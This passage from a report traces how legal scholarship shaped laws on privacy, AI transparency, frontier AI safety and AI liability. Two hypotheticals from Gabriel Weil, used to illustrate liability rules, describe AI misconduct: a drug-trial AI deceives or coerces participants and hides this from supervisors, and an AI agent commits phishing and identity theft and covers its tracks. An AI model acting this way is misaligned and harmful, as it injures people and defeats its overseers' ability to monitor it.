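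Neither the states nor Congress adopted everything the scholars wanted. Many states punish only people who intended to harass or harm the victim. Franks opposed that limit because some people post the images for money or attention and don't care about the person in them. Her organisation also criticised the federal removal duty, saying it lacked safeguards against false requests. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota agreed with the scholars that such laws can be consistent with free speech, and upheld their states' laws. The Illinois court cited the article.

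There is a strong case that Citron and Franks led some states to pass laws sooner and affected the wording of those laws. Their influence on the federal Act is harder to separate from that of the two students and the rise of AI image generators. Most states would probably have eventually passed a law without Citron and Franks, because few people wanted to defend the practice.

### The right to an explanation

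The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that computers make without human involvement and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved." It mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in its introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding on their own.

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation would create a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They read the regulation as requiring companies only to describe in general terms how their systems worked, and noted that legislators had considered a binding right to an explanation but left it out. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that the right did exist in substance, because the "meaningful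 information" the regulation requires must help a person understand and challenge the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interests against hers.

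The Court's reading was much closer to that of Selbst and Powles than to that of Wachter and her colleagues. But the Court relied on the regulation's wording and purpose and did not credit any of these scholars. The EU's 1995 data protection directive also included a similar right to information about the logic of automated decisions, before the academic debate began. So scholars didn't create the rule, and the Court could have reached the same reading without them.

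The Court may have drawn on academic work when it suggested that a company could explain a decision by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of "counterfactual" explanation in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. If the idea did come from them, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, helped to define what it requires. But the idea could also be common sense, because banks have long told customers that they would have got a loan with a higher income.

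### Neurorights in Chile

In 2017 two groups proposed new protections for the brain. The bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno argued for new human rights, including mental privacy and cognitive liberty. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and more than twenty others published a shorter set of priorities in Nature. Only Ienca and Andorno's article was legal scholarship in the strict sense.

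Yuste worked with Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator and doctor who specialized in science policy. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and information from it. The amendment came four years after the article, which is very fast. No crisis had occurred, and hardly any company in Chile had a reason to object, since few people owned a device that could read brain signals.

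The amendment had an effect in 2023, when Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected through a headset. Girardi had bought the headset and sued. The constitutional text is short, though, and a separate bill to define the rights in detail stalled in the lower house. The amendment stayed in force because voters rejected proposed replacement constitutions in 2022 and 2023.

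The claim that scholars influenced this law is convincing because the dates fit and the sponsor worked openly with Yuste. It is less clear whether the law needed the new idea. Critics such as Jan Christoph Bublitz argue that existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought already protect most of what neurorights would. A court might have ordered the same deletion under ordinary data protection law.

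### Robots as persons, platforms as fiduciaries

Lawyers have discussed legal personhood for machines for decades. Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) examined the question largely as a thought experiment. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, led the work on the resolution, which passed by 396 votes to 123.

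The Parliament's proposal for electronic persons went no further, because the Parliament can ask for EU legislation but normally only the Commission can propose it. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter opposing the idea, warning that it overestimated what robots could do and might let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission left electronic persons out of its AI strategy that month. A group of legal experts advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, and the Parliament agreed in 2020. Scholars may therefore have had more influence by opposing a proposal than by making one, although the Commission had shown little enthusiasm for it from the start.

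The second failure had stronger backing. In blog posts from 2014 and a 2016 article, Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary must act loyally in another person's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. Balkin thought this duty would let legislators regulate how companies use personal data without violating the First Amendment, because courts already accept that professionals may not reveal their clients' secrets.

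Balkin had prestige, a memorable phrase and good timing. In March 2018 news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That December Senator Brian Schatz and fourteen other senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies. Even Mark Zuckerberg said in 2019 that he found Balkin's idea intuitive. Schatz reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

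Some of the opposition came from other scholars. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in the Harvard Law Review in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who profit from the practices that harm users. They also feared that the label would make the companies look trustworthy and distract from breaking them up. But the academic criticism probably wasn't decisive, because Congress has failed for years to pass any general privacy law, with or without Balkin's idea. A broad duty of loyalty would have threatened the advertising business of several of the richest companies in the world.

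### What the successes share

The table shows the number of years from the main article to the first important legal result. If the law came before the article, it shows the number of years to the result that scholars usually cite.

| Proposal | Result | Years | Others who pushed | Crisis | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to privacy (1890) | Georgia court accepts it in 1905; most states follow | 15 | Plaintiffs, newspapers, Prosser and the American Law Institute | Outcry over the 1902 ruling | Yes, but weak against the press |
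| Transformative use (1990) | Supreme Court adopts it in 1994 | 4 | Publishers and artists in lawsuits | None | Yes, narrower since 2023; AI cases undecided |
| Net neutrality (2003) | Binding federal rules in 2010 | 7 | Technology companies, campaigners, President Obama | Comcast's interference with BitTorrent | Not federally; yes in California and the EU |
| Crime of sharing intimate images (2014) | Laws in every state and a federal Act by 2025 | 11 | Victims, campaigners, senators, Melania Trump | Celebrity photo leak; AI fakes of schoolgirls | Yes |
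| Right to an explanation (2016) | EU court confirms it in 2025 | 9 | Privacy regulators and the customer who sued | None | Yes, so far |
| Neurorights (2017) | Chile's constitution, 2021 | 4 | Senator Girardi | None | Yes, but without detailed rules |
| Electronic persons (2017 resolution) | None | – | Members of the European Parliament | None | – |
| Information fiduciaries (2016) | None | – | Senator Schatz and co-sponsors | Cambridge Analytica | – |

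The clearest similarity among the successful proposals is that they asked for a fairly small step from existing law. Warren and Brandeis presented the right to privacy as the principle behind old cases, Leval explained a factor that was already in the statute, and Citron and Franks extended a familiar idea about consent. One failed proposal asked for a new kind of legal person, and the other for a new kind of relationship between companies and their customers. Net neutrality falls in between, and it had the most trouble lasting.

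Support from someone with the power to turn an idea into law also helped. Leval needed only one court, while Schatz needed a majority in both chambers of Congress. Leval and Prosser held official positions that let them spread their own ideas, and Brandeis later gained one. A professor without such a position can find an ally, as Yuste did in Girardi, or campaign for years, as Franks did and as Elizabeth Warren did for the consumer finance bureau.

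The successful proposals faced strong opposition less often. Almost nobody lobbied against Chile's amendment or defended people who post intimate images. Internet providers fought net neutrality for two decades and have mostly beaten it at the federal level. A proposal to make AI developers pay for accidents looks more like net neutrality or information fiduciaries in the opposition it would face.

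Neither prestige nor a crisis distinguishes the proposals that succeeded from those that failed. Balkin's failed although he was among the best-known constitutional scholars in the country and a scandal had helped his case. Wu succeeded after publishing in a new specialist journal in Colorado, and Citron and Franks after publishing in a journal outside the most prestigious group. Eight cases are too few to support a rule. A new proposal's chances are much worse than six in eight, because even the two failures reached a parliamentary vote or a Senate bill, and most articles never get that far.

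## Frontier AI safety laws: from expert report to statute

Governments sometimes commission scholars to advise them, which gives the scholars a reader in government, something most law review articles never find, and often a bill awaiting their conclusions. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a well-documented American example. The legislature passed it in September 2025, three months after academics published a report that the governor had requested, and the law's opening section names their group. The bill that failed the year before, two committee analyses and similar laws in New York and Illinois make it possible to check how much of SB 53 came from the report.

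### The veto and the working group

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the earlier bill, SB 1047, which reached Governor Newsom in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definitions. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

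Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it did not account for how people used the models. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill that summer.

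The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Most of its contributors were computer scientists and policy researchers, but several were legal scholars. Cuéllar had been a law professor at Stanford and a justice of California's Supreme Court, and Daniel Ho of Stanford and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard were senior advisers. Lawrence Lessig, Pamela Samuelson and other law professors reviewed a draft. The group also posted the draft online in March and received more than 60 responses.

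Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They recommended that companies disclose more about their models, that outsiders be able to check those disclosures, and that governments collect reports of harm. They declined to argue for or against any bill.

### What the states adopted

In the first half of 2025, SB 53 was a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties in July, three weeks after the report came out.

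The table compares the report's main recommendations with SB 53 before and after that change, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as finally amended, and Illinois's SB 315. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Report's recommendation | SB 53, early 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices | No | Large developers publish a safety framework, and risk summaries with each new model | Similar to California | Similar to California, with frameworks due from 2028 |
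| Outsiders assess the risks | No | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | No audit | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | No | No | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Employees who work on safety risks | None in the Act | Similar to California |
| Developers must report incidents, and users may | No | Developers within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; the public may report | Developers within 72 hours | Developers within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger; the public may report |
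| Thresholds that can change | No | 10^26 operations, with yearly advice from a state department on updating the definitions | Same threshold | Same threshold, with a state agency recommending any updates |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. All three require companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. None sets a safety standard that a model must meet.

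No state adopted the report's proposed safe harbour for outside researchers, which resembled the one for people who look for security holes in software. The report recommended it because companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing, and it quoted research finding that researchers who expose flaws risk losing their accounts. The report also recommended that companies disclose more about where they got their training data and how people use their models. SB 53 requires neither disclosure, although California already had a separate law on training data. Apart from whistleblower protection, the measures SB 53 took from the report were mostly ones that leading companies already followed voluntarily or that SB 1047 had proposed.

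### What California cut

The Assembly's privacy committee analysed SB 53 twice. Its July analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), noted that Wiener's new text did not require independent audits, although the report favoured outside assessment. The committee's staff quoted the report at length on this point, and Wiener agreed to require annual audits from 2030, which would give an auditing industry time to develop. The committee also limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million, a figure it took from a proposal Anthropic published nine days before the hearing.

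Legislators had removed most of these additions by September. The second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes and says they were made "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Before the cuts | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
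| Changes to the definitions | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries go to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

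Only some of the cuts went against the report. It had advised starting with a narrow definition of reportable harm and accepted that companies should keep some sensitive information private. But the removed audit provision was in line with the report's emphasis on independent evaluation, according to the committee's September analysis.

Both sides could use the report to argue about SB 53's revenue threshold. The report warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, quoted that warning in a letter asking for changes to the bill. But the report also accepted that a revenue test could make sense if the aim was to protect start-ups, which was the committee's reason for adding one.

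The legislature's description of the danger also became milder. The July text said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks if developers were careless. The enacted version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says only that "there is concern". The report was closer to the July wording, saying that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since its March draft.

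### How audits returned in Illinois

Illinois did not get the idea of audits from the California report. Bommasani and colleagues themselves noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits.

New York's law does not require audits. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state initially passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. The California committee also thought the RAISE Act required audits, but its footnote links to a draft earlier than the one New York passed. Legislators may therefore have removed the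 requirement before the June vote rather than in the later negotiations. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois proposal in May 2026. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Secure AI, a non-profit that had also sponsored SB 53, testified for the bill and helped to amend it. Trade groups objected to the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called them an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. This objection was weak because the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though Kudon replied that AI companies are growing so fast that this will soon not be much.

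A better objection was that the bill did not define an auditor. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. Legislators then specified who could conduct audits and what the audit report must contain, and delayed the audit requirement until 2028. Schweikert attributes these and other amendments to requests from the state's emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who requested which changes. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5.

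Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The Senate's text of the act also forbids making the auditor's pay depend on the result. The Illinois audits start two years earlier than the audits California dropped would have. The public will also see more of them, because under California's version the company would have kept the full report and sent a summary to the attorney general.

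The audit is still limited to checking whether a company complied with the Act, including whether it followed its own published framework. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge the framework's quality. A company that promises little will therefore pass more easily. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that several developers' frameworks are too vague to audit.

The largest AI developers had changed their positions substantially since 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that year, while Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after winning amendments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In Illinois, both companies testified for a bill that included audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws".

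OpenAI's stated reason was that matching state laws could become a national standard, since Congress had not passed one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls this "reverse federalism". Agreeing had also become less expensive, because California already required the companies to publish frameworks and Illinois mainly added the cost of an auditor. A company that expects to comply anyway also has some reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules. Anthropic made that argument for SB 53, writing that without the law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

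### Did the report make the difference?

There are three plausible accounts of how SB 53 came about. The report may have supplied the bill's content. It may have made ideas from SB 1047 politically safer to adopt. Or the AI companies may have decided how far the law could go, regardless of what the experts wrote.

The text of SB 53 is the best evidence that the report supplied the law's content. Several of the law's findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word. For example, the report called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency", and the law repeats the sentence without third-party evaluations. The July text had already dropped them from the sentence, before the September cuts.

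A less obvious match is more convincing. SB 53 lists what the Department of Technology should consider when it advises on the definitions, including how early a developer can know that the law applies to it, how complex that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The report recommends the same three considerations, in the same order, for choosing a threshold. A drafter is unlikely to have arrived at them independently. But the match concerns a minor provision, and the copied findings impose no duties on anyone. The evidence shows that Wiener's drafters used the report, but not that they took the main rules from it.

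Wiener's office claimed more broadly, in its press release *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the governor's experts. The senator was seeking the governor's signature, so he had a strong incentive to describe the bill that way.

SB 53's main rules can be traced more clearly to SB 1047 than to the expert report. SB 1047 already required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and report safety incidents, and it protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute. The companies' own practices are another source, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, according to SB 53's findings. The committee's September analysis lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the report as inspirations for SB 53.

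Newsom's signature also suggests that the report provided political cover. He had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. SB 53 is open to the same objection, since it uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, but he signed it. By then the bill was much weaker, and its supporters could say that it followed advice he had asked for. The documents don't show which of these mattered more to him.

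The companies' objections are a better explanation than political cover for why SB 53 is so much weaker than SB 1047, because the report did not recommend dropping the shutdown requirement or the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said that it and many other developers already followed the practices the bill would require. SB 53 also created no new liability for harm, which a separate group of bills addresses.

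Audits are the most useful test of the report's influence, because the experts and the companies wanted different things. The report favoured outside assessment and the committee added audits to the bill because of it, but legislators removed them within two months to satisfy opponents. Only Illinois passed an audit requirement, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, backed that bill. This is one provision in three states, and Illinois legislators might have passed the audits without the companies' support. But it suggests that an expert report can get a costly duty into a bill more easily than it can keep it there.

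However, the only companies whose consent seems to have mattered were the few that the laws mainly regulate. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright and lost. The three business groups that wanted changes did not get the 60-day period to fix violations that they asked for. In Illinois, the trade associations lost on audits.

Wiener would probably have brought a new bill even without the report, since he introduced SB 53 while the working group was still writing. It might well have contained similar disclosure rules. But Newsom would have found it harder to sign one so soon after his veto, and supporters would have had less to say to wavering legislators. The report probably affected when California passed a law more than how the law was worded.

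### The EU code of practice

The European Union gave its experts more power over the text. The AI Act of 2024 already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but it left the details to a code of practice. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, many of them academics. They included two law professors, Alexander Peukert of Frankfurt and Céline Castets-Renard of Ottawa, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

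Two vice-chairs, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, also worked on the California report, and Bengio reviewed its draft. Bommasani had led an academic index that scores AI developers on transparency, which the California report cites repeatedly as evidence that companies disclose too little. Published work like this probably helps researchers get invited onto commissions, which would give scholarship another way to influence law. Few researchers can do so, because governments appoint few people and tend to choose from universities and institutes they already know.

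The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations could comment, and the AI developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The text changed a good deal during the process.

- The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers must assess. The final code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must still look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.
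- The drafts asked for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The final code kept this, but a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
- The third draft asked developers to find out whether datasets they obtained from others had respected website owners' instructions not to copy their content. The final code dropped this.
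- Developers send their safety frameworks and reports to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The European code calls for companies to publish less than SB 53 does. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener made the same comparison, noting that California's disclosures are less detailed but public. The code calls for more outside checking than any of the American laws. Its evaluators test the model itself, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and met the law's other requirements.

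Outside evaluation probably survived in Europe partly because the companies could not avoid the underlying duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore had a reason to accept a text they had not written. In California, by contrast, the governor might have vetoed a stronger bill, as he had vetoed an earlier one.

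## AI liability: from law review article to bill

The state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, instead wants developers to pay when their systems hurt people, even if nobody can prove that the developers were careless. No government commissioned his work. He posted a draft article in January 2024, and a year later a Rhode Island legislator introduced a bill that Weil had helped to design. Publication in a law review has taken longer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, lists Weil's article as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, under a new title.

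### Why Weil wants liability without proof of fault

In most American injury cases, the plaintiff must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil* (2025), Weil told Rhode Island legislators that courts apply this test narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to ask only whether AI developers used established safety techniques. But leading experts think it will take technical breakthroughs to make powerful future systems safe, so a developer could use every established technique and still release a dangerous system.

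He thinks product liability would help only a little. It applies only to commercial sellers, and a plaintiff who challenges a design usually has to show that a safer one was practical, which is close to proving negligence. Its strictest branch covers manufacturing defects, which software rarely has because it is copied so accurately.

Under strict liability, developers are liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, defends this rule on economic grounds, arguing that developers currently impose risks on other people without paying for them. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to invent new ones. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil (2024),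 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the article behind the bills, considers extending that category to the training and deployment of advanced AI.

### Making a near miss expensive

Strict liability doesn't work for the largest risks, because a company that causes a trillion-dollar disaster can't pay for it. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in smaller cases where the same system could easily have done something far worse.

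He gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

compensation = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

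expected catastrophic harm = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

punitive damages per participant = $2 billion / 100 = $20 million

The developer would pay $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. But it would expect to pay that much only if a small accident was certain to happen first. If the drug trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created, and a court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil's formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, allows for this if juries divide by the compensable harm the developer should have expected. But he also suggests they could simply estimate the harm the system actually did, which gives the lower award of $2 billion.

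Either award would face legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to drop that requirement. The Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and Weil's example reaches 200 times. *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives him some support, since the Court upheld a ratio of more than 500, partly because the defendant's fraud could have cost its victim millions.

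Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before a failure has given them any evidence. That is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable. He accepts that the scheme would work badly if companies didn't expect small accidents to come before large ones.

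### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Weil's influence on Rhode Island's AI liability bill is unusually well documented for a law professor. Representative Lauren Carson introduced H5224 on 29 January 2025, and Weil testified for it on 11 February. He wrote in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that he "helped design" the Senate version, which Senator Victoria Gu sponsored. The Rhode Island General Assembly's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), quotes him in support.

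H5224, a 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, would make a developer liable when its model injures someone who was not using it. The developer would be liable only if the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and versions derived from them.

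In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under H5224, the developer would still be liable. Because many wrongs depend on intent, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind of a person who behaved that way, unless the evidence persuaded it otherwise.

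A developer could defend itself by proving either that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that the model merely performed worse than the user expected without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. These defences add less than they seem to, because the victim must already show that the conduct would be wrongful in a human. A developer would therefore be liable even if it had taken care, but only for model conduct that would be wrongful in a human, much as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs.

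The House committee held H5224 for further study on the day Weil testified, and the Senate committee did the same with its version in March. Rhode Island committees do this with most bills after a first hearing, so these decisions are weak evidence of what the members thought of the idea.

Carson tried again in February 2026 with H8052, also titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). It would cover AI systems of any size and protect users as well as bystanders. But its two defences would also defeat claims under existing law. Today, if a developer skips a cheap safety test and its medical system gives harmful advice that a careful doctor might also have given, the patient could sue over the missing test. H8052 would probably bar that claim. The defences also refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines. It isn't clear who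 made these changes, and the loss of existing claims conflicts with Weil's aim of closing a gap in the law. The committee held this bill for further study too, on 26 March, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

Alex Bores introduced a similar bill in New York in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8833*, 2025). Its definition of a covered model matches Rhode Island's almost word for word, but both bills took that wording from California's SB 1047. The summary in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) is better evidence of a common source, because it lists the same presumption about the AI's state of mind and the same unusual defence for a "capabilities failure". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also reported that Weil had worked with legislators in both states. The bill went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January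 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year unless it passes. Bores had far more success with another bill, the RAISE Act.

### A model bill for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that Alex Tsalidis wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, as Weil's article suggested, but applies only when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and no developer could use a contract to shift its liability to its business customers.

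The table compares these texts with Weil's article. Its last row applies each of them to his drug trial.

| | Weil's article | Rhode Island H5224 | Rhode Island H8052 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability however careful the developer was | Yes | If the AI's conduct would be wrongful in a human | If the AI's conduct would be wrongful in a human | For catastrophes only |
| Punitive damages for uncompensable risks | Yes | No | No | No |
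| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developer pays when a user deliberately causes harm | Not limited to accidents | No | No | Yes, if it is a catastrophe |
| Result in the drug trial | $2.01 billion | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing, because too few people were hurt |

None of the bills includes Weil's most original idea. The ARCH Act reverses it, since it doesn't cover near misses and makes developers liable only for disasters, some of which they couldn't afford to pay for. The act would still work for harm of a few billion dollars, which the largest companies could cover.

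The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't credit Weil, and he wasn't the only possible source. Renee Henson argued in the Temple Law Review in 2024 that AI's catastrophic harms should fall under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which is a closer match to the bill than Weil's proposal. In the same month as the first bill, the institute published a second model bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which relies on ordinary product liability instead. Most state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by then, so neither bill has much chance of passing before 2027.

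### Proposals to limit liability, and Europe's retreat

Illinois considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would have qualified for this protection by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Under the bill, a developer could have owed nothing to the 100 participants in Weil's drug trial if they were seriously injured.

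OpenAI testified for the bill, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reported that by May OpenAI had told the Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had merely been silent about it. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the audit bill that became law. The professors were on the winning side, but so was Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and there had been a public outcry.

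The European Commission gave up a much milder proposal. Its proposed AI liability directive of 2022 would have kept the requirement to prove fault but helped victims obtain evidence and show that an AI system caused their injury. The legal experts who rejected electronic persons in 2019 had recommended this kind of help, along with strict liability for some high-risk technology. On 11 February 2025, the day Weil testified in Rhode Island, the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025).

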